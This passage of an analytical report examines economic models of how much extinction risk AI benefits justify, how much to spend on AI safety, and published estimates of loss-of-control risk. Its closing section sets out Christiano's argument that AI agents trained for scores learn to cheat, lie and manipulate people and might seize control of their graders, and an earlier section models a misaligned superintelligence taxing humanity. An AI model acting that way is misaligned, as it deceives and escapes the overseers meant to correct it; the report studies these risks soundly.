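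Jones uses the ceiling in a richer model, in which people either launch the AI permanently or never do, and the danger is a one-off launch risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a 1% yearly chance of dying, which gives a life expectancy of 100. Jones also discounts the future at 1% a year. Let R be the sum of the death rate and the discount rate. With a curvature of 2, the value of the whole future is

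7/R − 1/(R + g).

Without AI, R is 2% and g is 2%, so the value is 350 − 25 = 325. A successful launch raises it to 341.7 if it brings 10% growth, and to 350 if it immediately brings infinite consumption. The break-even launch risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%, for 10% growth, and 7.1% for infinite consumption. The two risks are close because 10% growth soon raises people's utility most of the way to its upper limit.

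Even without AI, ordinary growth brings the world closer to the ceiling over time, so people would accept less risk for AI's benefits. If that growth stopped, they would accept a 14% risk of extinction for infinite wealth, twice as much as when the economy grows at 2%.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% |
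| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones gives every row except the one for 1.5, which follows from his formula. The decimal places suggest more precision than the model has. In slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), he puts the acceptable risk for 10% growth at curvatures of 2 and 3 at "2% or less", although his working paper gives 4.9% for a curvature of 2.

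### How curved utility really is

Jones prefers a curvature above 1, partly because of what happens otherwise. With log utility or less curvature, any launch risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite wealth, which he calls unappealing. But rejecting an assumption because of where it leads is different from measuring it. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned the assumption in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*

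Lashkari estimated curvature from studies of how much more people pay for safety as they get richer. When income rises by 10%, the price people put on a risk to their lives rises by about 5% to 10%. In Jones's model, the second percentage divided by the first equals the curvature plus 1/v. Since 1/v is about 0.17, curvature would be only 0.3 to 0.8, below log utility's curvature of 1.

With a curvature of 0.5, Jones's simple model breaks down. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, falls from 6 towards 2 as people get richer, so it never reaches 10, the point at which they should switch the AI off. Their chance of survival drops towards zero, but growing wealth improves the survivors' lives faster than that chance falls. Hardly anyone would accept certain extinction in the long run in return for an ever smaller chance of surviving with ever greater wealth.

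This is better evidence against extending the studies so far than for taking the gamble. The studies compare people with ordinary incomes who face tiny risks, so they can't show how much anyone would value a 55-fold rise in consumption. Other measurements of curvature are higher. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by the pseudonymous harsimony (2024), puts measured curvature at about 1.5, which would allow a launch risk of 10% for growth alone.

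*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) confirms that a curvature of 1 is the important dividing line. Above it, a planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. At 1 or below, the planner tolerates much more, and the amount rises with growth. The paper also considers a yearly risk that grows with the economy, in proportion to the logarithm of consumption. The acceptable long-run risk is still rather small.

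### Why longer life is different

Extra money can improve any one year of life only so much, but adding years to a life avoids that limit. If medicine halves a person's yearly chance of dying from disease, she can expect to live more years, each worth about as much as the ones she already has. Jones says that such gains are "in the same units" as extinction risk. If AI cut the yearly risk of death from cancer and heart disease by half a percentage point and raised the yearly risk of extinction by the same amount, a selfish person's chance of surviving would be unchanged.

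In the richer model, cutting the death rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers R from 2% to 1.5% and doubles life expectancy to 200 years. Together with 10% growth, this raises the value of the future from 325 to 458, so people with a curvature of 2 would accept a launch risk of 29%. Longer life accounts for nearly all of that risk, since they would still accept about 26% without any extra growth.

If AI abolished death from every other cause, the acceptable risk would be about 53%. Bostrom's threshold is much higher because his simplest model has no discount rate, so it gives full weight to years many centuries away.

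The 29% figure assumes that death rates fall as soon as the AI is launched, and that they would never fall without it. The first assumption is doubtful because clinical trials take time. If the medicine took 20 years to arrive, the acceptable risk would drop to 23%. If ordinary research would also have halved death rates within 50 years, it would drop to about 12%. The case for taking a large risk depends on how much sooner AI would bring longer life, and on whether more limited systems could bring it instead.

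### Caring more about the future

Jones's planner counts future people as well as those now alive. The 1% discount rate in his model is the planner's rate of preference for earlier benefits minus the birth rate, because births increase the number of people who will enjoy later benefits. Jones then lowers this net rate to −0.45%, which gives later generations much more weight.

The acceptable launch risk is lower if AI does not raise life expectancy. With a curvature of 2, people would accept a 3.1% risk for infinite wealth, down from 7.1%. Ordinary growth would eventually make later generations nearly as well off as infinite wealth would, so AI would mainly help earlier generations, while extinction would deprive all of them of everything. The acceptable risk approaches zero as the total discount rate R approaches zero.

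If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. In Jones's model, people keep having children at the same rate, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. When the planner barely discounts the future, the extra people in distant centuries account for most of the total welfare.

Jones gives a second example to show that the result doesn't depend on endless extra growth. In it, a fixed number of people are born each year, and AI doubles their lifespans. The population ends up twice as large, so a planner who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept a 50% chance of extinction.

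But on this accounting, doubling the number of births would be worth as much as doubling everybody's lifespan, because the planner values total years lived and gives no extra weight to sparing anyone an early death. The example also assumes that life expectancy will never double without AI. If ordinary medicine would double it in 300 years, AI would bring only 300 years of benefit while risking the whole future, and the acceptable risk would fall back towards zero.

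Jones also leaves out the option of waiting. He considers only launching at the present risk or never launching, whereas in Binder's model, people who care about the far future spend decades on safety work before they launch. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety work has reduced the risk as far as it can, and only then make a calculation like his.

harsimony objects to keeping the birth rate fixed, since an AI that could double human lifespans would probably change how many children people have too. It might also create digital minds whose welfare counts. But if the planner values every additional person equally, the acceptable risk rises in a straight line with population growth, and fast enough growth would justify certain extinction. harsimony therefore tries versions in which each increase in population matters less than the one before, and compares them for an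 AI that raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year.

| Model | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Jones's original | 30% |
| Population growth replaces the fall in deaths | 52% |
| Value grows with the logarithm of population | 36% |
| Value of a larger population levels off faster | 8% |

Nobody has measured how much society's welfare depends on the number of people in it, so the evidence doesn't favor 8% over 52%. The disagreement is about population ethics, so a better forecast of AI would not settle it.

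### Growth without AI, and pauses for safety

In Jones's simple model, the economy stops growing when people switch off the AI. Houlden assumes it keeps growing at 2% a year, and spreads the risk over the years the AI runs. With 10% growth under AI, a yearly risk of 1% and a curvature just above 1, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15.

This happens for two reasons. The AI now adds only eight percentage points of growth, so people should stop when the price of life reaches 8 instead of 10. Extinction would also destroy more, because the future would include ordinary growth, and this raises the price from the start. With log utility and a 5% discount rate, the price starts at 6.4 and reaches 8 after 16 years. With a curvature of 2, it starts at 8.8, so people should never switch the AI on. The four and a half years in the original model depended on assuming no growth without AI.

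Houlden then adds a six-month pause for safety work. The AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and the pause lowers that risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause makes people better off only if curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. Its effect on the value of the future ranges from a loss of around 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. Someone who thought the best and worst results equally likely would choose the pause.

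Last, Houlden lets people choose how long to pause, with each year of work cutting the yearly risk by 10% or 20%. At the slower rate, a five-year pause cuts the risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause cuts it to 0.27%. The original results suggested that people should pause only if safety progress was fast and they had either low curvature or a low discount rate. In many of the cases Houlden tried, it was best not to pause at all.

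That conclusion was wrong. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction saying that the program had stopped at a local optimum, a choice better than those close to it but worse than some farther away. According to the corrected results, people should pause in cases where the original results implied they should not. Houlden left the old table in place, so a reader who skips the note at the top would still get the wrong result.

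The corrected advice is not a strong argument for pausing either. With a curvature of 2, a 2% discount rate and safety progress of 10% a year, the best pause in Houlden's model lasts about 14 years but raises the value of the future by only about 1%. The danger is low to begin with, since people facing a 1% yearly risk would run the AI for less than two and a half years. A pause would matter much more if the starting risk were high, as it is in most of Bostrom's and Binder's examples.

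### One death in ten, or one chance in ten that everyone dies

In Jones's models, the death of 10% of the population is equivalent to a 10% chance of human extinction. Jones notes that many people think the two shouldn't be equivalent, and that acting on this view could lead to more caution.

The models can treat the death of a tenth of humanity as equal to a 10% chance of extinction because in them population always grows at a fixed rate from its present level. Every later generation is then a tenth smaller, which is the same expected loss as a 10% chance that there are no later generations. But real populations can recover. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, yet within about two centuries the population had returned to its earlier level. Survivors can also find out what went wrong and prevent it from happening again.

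*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) distinguishes how extinction risk affects an individual from how it affects society. An individual's own death and the extinction of humanity have the same effect on her expected welfare, since she is dead either way. For society, extinction is worse than individual deaths because no births can follow it to replace the people who died. The right discount rate for society is therefore the individual death rate plus the extinction risk, minus the birth rate.

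Suppose 1% of people die each year and as many are born, so the population stays the same size. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of extinction each year. Each person's yearly risk of death rises from 1% to about 2%, which they might regard as a serious but ordinary health hazard. Humanity's chance of dying out within a century rises from zero to 63%.

The paper's title refers to a further problem, which is that people who take more extinction risk for granted discount the future more, so they think they would gain less by protecting it. Someone who is sure that a nuclear war will end civilization in 50 years has little reason to worry about what AI might do in 60. Treating a danger as a fixed discount rate can discourage people from reducing it.

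On the person-affecting view, the individual calculation is nearly right, though it leaves out what people want for their children. On the impersonal view, Jones's figures can be far too high if later generations could get the same benefits in any other way.

### Whose risk aversion counts

Even with the same curvature, people with different levels of consumption would accept very different risks. With a curvature of 2, the average American would run the AI for at least a short while if the yearly risk was below about 1.7%. Someone with half the average consumption values a year of life at two and a half years of her own consumption, so she would accept a yearly risk of up to 4%. Someone with twice the average consumption would accept less than 0.8%.

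In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones concludes that poor countries may be more willing than rich ones to risk extinction for the benefits of AI. That is plausible if poor people would share in the growth. If most of it went to the owners of machines in rich countries, people in poor countries would bear the same risk for much less benefit, and their poverty would be no reason to accept it.

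Jones also worries that the entrepreneurs making the decisions about AI may tolerate far more risk than the average person does. SIEPR quotes Sam Altman as saying in 2015, shortly before OpenAI was founded, that AI would probably "sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

Averaging everyone's preferences doesn't solve the problem. Suppose half the population would accept a launch risk of up to 35% and the other half only 5%. A planner who used the average of 20% would launch at a risk of 10%, even though that is twice the risk half the population would accept.

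Estimates of the value of a statistical life come largely from choices people make for themselves. A roofer who takes a more dangerous job for higher pay has agreed to the danger and can quit, but nobody can opt out of the launch of an advanced AI. Governments do impose small risks without asking each person, for example when they set a speed limit, but voters can change the limit after seeing how many people die under it. So Haggstrom's demand for majority consent is as relevant to Jones's planner as to Bostrom's surgeon.

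### What the made-up numbers are good for

Jones describes the yearly risks of 1% and 2% in his simple model as "completely made up". He chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt. In his richer model, he instead calculates what launch risk would be acceptable and leaves others to estimate the actual risk. The result still depends on the assumed curvature, discount rate and value of life. For people with a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk for 10% growth is 2.6% if a year of life is worth 12 years of consumption instead of 6, and 8.7% if it is worth only 3.

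Doubt about the risk may be a reason for caution. Lashkari raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, which means preferring known odds to unknown ones. A strongly ambiguity-averse planner judges each choice by the worst probability that seems credible. If credible estimates of launch risk ran from 0.1% to 20%, such a planner would assume 20%, and with a curvature of 1.5 or more, no gain in wealth would justify launching. The planner would also have to assume the worst credible dangers of a world without AI.

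Lashkari adds that a catastrophe could take forms other than extinction, such as mass unemployment or power concentrated in a few hands. Jones counts extinction as zero and every other outcome as a success with high growth. The possibility that most people would survive in misery should lower the value of launching, and such a world might be worth less than zero.

He also points out that people learn about the danger as they use the technology, so they don't have to decide everything at the start. If the first year of a limited deployment reveals a serious fault, they can stop, as long as the fault shows up before it kills everyone and somebody has the power to switch the system off. That makes a gradual start worth more than Jones's single gamble suggests. Jones told SIEPR that "any investments in reducing that risk are really valuable", a conclusion that doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

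## How much it would pay to spend on control

The value of such investments depends on how much a lower risk is worth and how much safety the money buys. Jones earlier asked how much extinction risk the benefits of AI would justify. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, he assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. His main calculation counts only people alive today.

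### What removing a 1% risk is worth

At $10 million for a statistical life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 that the American economy produces per person in a year. Because the payment protects decades of life, it makes sense to spread it over ten years, at about 12% of GDP a year, or over 20 years, at about 6%. These figures are upper limits, because they apply only if the money removes the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, people should pay at most a tenth as much.

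Jones compares this with Covid, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed home and businesses closed. If that was reasonable for a 0.3% risk, a similar sacrifice might be reasonable for AI, since many experts think its risk is at least as large.

The comparison makes large sums look less strange, but it doesn't show that they are worth paying. The 0.3% died despite the precautions that cost the 4%, so the figure doesn't measure how many deaths those precautions prevented. Staying at home also reduced infections within weeks, whereas nobody can be sure what a year of safety research will achieve. As Jones concedes, few people think the response to Covid was the best possible.

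### From spending to safety

To go further, Jones needs a rule for how spending lowers risk. If people spend a share s of GDP on safety each year, he assumes that the chance of extinction at the end of the period is

δ(s) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−as).

Here δ₀ is the risk without spending, φ is the fraction of it that money could ever remove, and a measures how effective the money is. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, money can remove half of it, and the period lasts ten years. Spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it only to 0.625%.

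People should keep adding money until the last dollar buys a dollar's worth of safety. Jones writes this condition as

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × L,

where η is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and L is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. At $10 million a life and $56,000 of consumption a year, L is about 180. If η is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

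The full model gives much larger answers.

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with a 1% starting risk | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
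| Baseline, plus one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best amount to spend is zero when even the first dollar would bring less than a dollar of benefit. In Jones's approximation, this happens when the product of three numbers is less than 1: the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the value of removing all the removable risk, in years of income. In the baseline these are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, so the product is 3. If the starting risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

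Jones also ran ten million simulations, drawing the starting risk from between 0% and 2% and varying the other assumptions widely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Very few fell in between because returns fall slowly in the model, so if the first dollar is worth spending, many more usually are too. The rest of a person's life is worth so many years of income that a small cut in risk can justify a large sacrifice, even without counting future generations.

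### Counting all ten years of the cost

These results have a problem, because the baseline spending costs four times what it is worth. People who give up 15.8% of their income every year for ten years lose 1.58 years of income. In return, their risk of death falls by 0.33 percentage points. Jones values the life they would have left after those ten years at about 120 years of income, so the reduction is worth 0.4 of a year. The spending is also above the ceiling of 12% a year for removing the entire risk.

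The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in this draft (version 0.5). Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when he calculates the cost. If both sides count all ten years, the number of years drops out of the test of whether the first dollar is worth spending. The baseline product becomes 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, and the best spending is zero. The other rows of the table also fall to zero, except the last, which falls to 2.7%.

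Over a ten-year period, the mismatch has the same effect as overstating the risk tenfold. Spending 15.8% of GDP is therefore right if the starting risk is 10%, and 8.3% is right if it is 5%. If the starting risk is below about 2.4%, the best amount to spend in the model is zero. A rough recalculation with Jones's own ranges suggests that zero would be best in more than four out of five simulations. His claim that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios is wrong for the risks he assumed, but it holds if one accepts the survey of AI researchers he cites, in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

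Even at a 1% risk, safety work can be worth the money. Jones's result of zero optimal spending depends on his assumption that the first dollars achieve very little. In his baseline, the first $280 billion, or 1% of a year's American GDP, lowers the risk by only about 0.0035 percentage points. Real safety work probably starts with cheaper and more effective projects. His simpler condition allows for this, because if a 1% rise in spending always cuts risk by 0.01%, the first dollars do far more than later ones. Counting all ten years of cost, that condition gives optimal spending of 0.18% of GDP, or about $50 billion a year.

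### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

A less ambitious approach is to judge whether a particular list of projects is worth its price, without trying to find the best possible budget. Shulman and Thornley do this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They start from Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply about a 1.85% chance per decade of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. This puts an average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

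The proposed package of precautions would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. Most of the money would go to defenses against pandemics, such as prototype vaccines and a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion.

Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

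Their support for the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in catastrophic risk is thin. They ask readers to imagine a great many worlds like ours and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, which restates the assumption more vividly. Their evidence on pandemics is better, because diseases as bad as Covid have appeared about once a century. The AI projects get some of their credibility from being in the same package as the pandemic projects.

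But the AI projects are also cheap. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, or about one chance in 65,000. Someone who doubts most safety research could still think the spending would reduce the risk by that much.

### Why not appeal to future generations

Shulman and Thornley advise governments not to base this spending on longtermism, which they describe as particular concern for humanity's long-term future. They have in mind a strong form, which holds that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Many voters don't believe that. The view also justifies too much, since a government that acted on it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies that could rebuild civilization, and voters would soon remove that government. American agencies already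 use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, under which people pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them.

They also think the longtermist policy would add little safety, because the best projects come first and later ones overlap with them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered virus escapes and a 10% chance that an escaped virus ends civilization, which makes the total risk 1%. A project that halves either chance cuts the total risk by half a percentage point if it comes first, but by only a quarter of a point if another project has already halved the other chance. For the few things that mainly benefit later generations, such as refuges, governments could spend what citizens are willing to give. If each American would give $5 a year, governments could spend $1.65 billion a year.

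This is plausible for money but less so for time. In the earlier example with a 50% launch risk, counting future generations raised the justified delay from about 18 years to 38. If control requires waiting as well as spending, the two policies could differ greatly.

Neither argument explains why private companies would pay. Suppose a safety project lowers everyone's risk of death by one in a million. If a life is valued at $10 million, the project is worth $3.3 billion to all Americans together but only $100,000 to a company's 10,000 employees. A company that counts only the benefit to its employees would not pay $1 million for it. Jones therefore raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

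### What developers spend now

Shulman and Thornley say the world spends less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, but they rely on an estimate from 2020. One company may now spend several times that on computing power alone.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.38 billion of that on serving paying customers and at least an estimated $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. Anthropic has estimated that safety took about 6% of its research computing in one week of 2026. If that share held for all six months and applied to the whole $5.93 billion, the company spent about $360 million on computing for safety, a rate of roughly $700 million a year.

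That is 4% of its computing bill and about 2% of its revenue. The figure leaves out salaries, and the 6% comes from labels that Anthropic calls best-effort, but the order of magnitude is still useful. One percent of American GDP would be about 400 times as much, and 15 times Anthropic's entire computing bill. The company has signed contracts for roughly $800 billion of further computing capacity.

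A total for the whole industry is harder to give. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had less than a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If all three had devoted 6% of their computing power to safety, that would have been less than 1.5% of the world total. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke counted companies' publications, but warns that this gives a short blog post the same weight as a major study.

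Some of what a company gives up for control never appears as safety spending. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns. The delay may have reduced the company's sales.

### Who should give up the computing power

Developers who want to do more safety research have to take chips from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that gives 50% of its computing power to making AI more capable, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Gan assumes this split, though it is in the range that recent company accounts suggest. The model covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outdoing the best human experts.

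At full speed, the chance of catastrophe in the model is 75%. Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8%, with the whole increase taken from service to customers, lowers it to 58%. Doing most of the safety work early lowers it to 51% for the same loss of service, because knowledge gained early protects people from then on. If the chance at full speed is instead 25%, doing most of the work early lowers it to 14%.

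The developer could instead take the chips from capability research. Customers would then wait longer for better models, but safety researchers would have more time before each one. The better source depends partly on what happens to the research chips after the 18 months. If they can all go to customers, delay loses a lot of benefit, and the developer should take computing power from customers now. If customers can't use the research chips, the developer should take some from research too.

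The best source of computing for extra safety also depends on how much capability research already uses. When research uses more than about 64% of the chips, trimming it causes little delay, so it becomes the better source. At least 73% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that Anthropic should free up computing for extra safety by slowing capability research. However, the 73% includes free users and the company's own use of Claude, so the true research share could be below 64%.

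The fall from 75% to 51% is much less certain than the reasoning about who should pay. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%. The fall to 51% therefore depends on safety research working about that well. If it is only a quarter as productive, nearly the same increase in the safety share lowers the risk from 97.9% to 96.8%. The starting risk is higher because routine safety work also achieves less.

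### Whether there is enough useful work to buy

A developer can reassign chips to safety work in an afternoon, but experienced safety researchers take years to train. If a government doubled the safety budget overnight, much of the money might go to higher salaries for the same people. Adding chips also has limited benefits. In Gan's model, raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, because half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power and the rest has diminishing returns.

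Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9%, but funders can check narrower results, such as how often a monitor catches an agent that exceeds its instructions, or whether hired attackers can steal a model. Turning those results into a probability of catastrophe still takes judgment. The table shows how much that judgment matters at different budget sizes, assuming a population of 330 million, a value of $10 million per life and no discounting.

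| Total spending | Fall in each American's risk of death that repays it |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 3.3 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 330,000 |
| $400 billion | 1 in 8,250 |
| 1% of GDP for ten years | 1 in 1,180 |
| 15.8% of GDP for ten years | 1 in 74, more than the whole 1% risk |

A vague belief that safety research does some good is enough to justify the first few billion dollars. To justify spending 1% of GDP for ten years, the research has to remove about a twelfth of a 1% risk, and a funder should want evidence that projects on that scale exist. A sensible government could therefore raise the budget in steps and see what each step achieves, but it would need to start early because the research takes time.

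Spending on the wrong work could also make things worse. Some safety research makes AI more capable, and a company required to devote a fixed share of its chips to safety would have a reason to count such work towards that share. Gan finds that uncertainty about how productive safety research is hardly changes the best way to divide the chips, but uncertainty about whether it also speeds up capability changes it much more. An auditor checking that share would have to know what each group of chips was working on, but Anthropic plans its computing as a single pool rather than by individual workload.

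## How likely loss of control is, and whether more time lowers the risk

The case for waiting depends on the launch risk and the rate at which safety work reduces it. The examples so far have mostly assumed a risk of 20% or 50% and a rate of 10% a year. Those numbers make the arithmetic easy, but nobody has measured them. People have published many estimates of the risk but hardly any of the rate.

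### Estimates of the risk

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe run from zero to near certainty. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks any such number is a wild guess, but he considers catastrophe from AI much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In Shapira's *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the podcast host and former investment banker Prakash Narayanan puts the chance at "literally zero". The economist Noah Smith, who also debated Shapira, puts it at 0.1%.

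In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests safety measures, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, as Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports. Hinton then told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). The AI researcher Gary Marcus expects AI to worsen cyberattacks and the threat of biological weapons, but he sees no credible way for it to wipe out humanity soon.

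Surveys give a better idea of typical opinion. The one Jones cites collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median estimate was 5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 10% for the chance that people's inability to control AI causes the same thing. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause such a disaster, so the second estimate should have been no higher than the first. Different researchers answered the two questions, but the higher second estimate still suggests that many of them had no settled view. Their answers are also old. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes enormous advances in the past year in how well AI works alone, hacks computers and speeds up AI research.

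The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a broader kind of disaster, one that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The surveyed experts attributed about two-thirds of this century's risk of such a disaster to AI, assuming AI advances rapidly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before one that large occurred.

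### Why the numbers differ

Christiano alone gave figures between 4% and 50% in the autumn of 2026. When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation on 9 September, he estimated the chance of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). In a November interview that thezvi quotes, he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as putting the chance that misaligned AI makes normal life impossible within a year at "perhaps 20%". He also compared the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip if developers build AI as fast as they can.

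He had partly changed his mind because new results in mathematics and computer science, along with METR's study of Anthropic's research, persuaded him that AI was advancing faster than he had thought. Much of the remaining difference between the estimates comes from their wording. The 20% includes side effects that would disrupt people's lives without killing them, and the 50% applies only to the fastest route. The figures are fairly consistent. He thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If half of those cases ended in a takeover, the risk for the year would be about 17%, and allowing for some chance that developers do slow down would bring it closer to 10%.

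| Who | Event | Date | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (median) | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 2023 | 5% |
| Hinton | AI causes extinction within 30 years | December 2024 | 10–20% |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone within ten years | September 2026 | over 10% |
| Christiano | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within three years | September 2026 | 15% |
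| Christiano, quoted by thezvi | Loss of control within one year | November 2026 | nearer 10% than 1% |
| Prakash Narayanan | AI doom by 2050 | 2026 | 0% |

Hinton's older estimate comes from La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). It works out to between 0.35% and 0.74% a year if the risk is spread evenly over 30 years, while Christiano's 15% over three years is about 5.3% a year. But Hinton was estimating extinction, and Christiano counts a permanent loss of control even if everyone survives it. Definitions also matter for low estimates. Prakash Narayanan gives a 5% chance that by 2050 people will have discarded every human body in favor of silicon, which others might well call extinction.

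Most of these figures also don't fit Bostrom's and Binder's formulas, which require the chance of catastrophe if someone launched superintelligence now. The published figures usually also reflect the chance that superintelligence doesn't arrive by a given date and the chance that people take precautions first. A researcher could think a launch today would have a 50% chance of catastrophe and still answer 5%, because she expects decades of careful work before anyone launches. In Bostrom's basic model, with safety progress of 10% a year, it is best to launch immediately if the starting risk is 5%, but to wait 9.4 years if it is 50%. Using her 5% in the model would therefore support an immediate launch, even though her estimate assumes decades of precautions. Christiano's 50% estimate is the closest of these figures to what the formulas require.

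Some of the disagreement is factual. Shapira also interviewed Stephen Casper, a professor who worries relatively little about rogue superintelligence, partly because he thinks intelligence might have a fairly low ceiling. Casper still wants to slow AI down, because he fears that a handful of companies will use it to weaken the public. Prakash Narayanan is confident that market competition will stop any one AI from taking control of the future, because somebody has to pay for every data center. Competition protects people only if AI systems don't cooperate against them, and copies of the same system might cooperate easily.

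In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) gives a more careful reason for hope. He argues that even a misaligned, greedy superintelligence far stronger than people could have reasons not to ruin them. If people can flee to a rival AI, taking too much drives the producers away. A patient AI also does better by leaving people something when they can't flee. If people produce 100 units of goods a year, an AI that seizes everything and ruins them gets 100 units once, while one that takes 40 units a year has more by the third year and keeps collecting. Even an AI with no long-term stake in humanity might pay for future goods in advance, since it can't steal what people haven't made yet. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people can neither punish nor escape, and that cares little about the future.

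Thompson's argument depends on people producing something the AI wants and can't get with fewer resources another way. If machines could make 200 units of output with the land and energy that people use to make 100, a patient AI would have a reason to replace them. And people who survived as taxpayers of a misaligned AI would still have lost control permanently, so the argument gives more reason to doubt extinction than to doubt a takeover.

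### Christiano's case for slowing down now

In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a president could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He has no mathematical model or set of similar past events on which to base his estimate of roughly even odds, so he calls any number a subjective opinion.

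His argument starts with training, where developers reward AI agents for getting high scores, and the agents increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. Penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches an agent to cheat more cleverly. People can correct the score or switch the agent off, so a sufficiently capable agent might come to treat them as obstacles. It could then guarantee a high score by taking control of the people and machines that do the grading.

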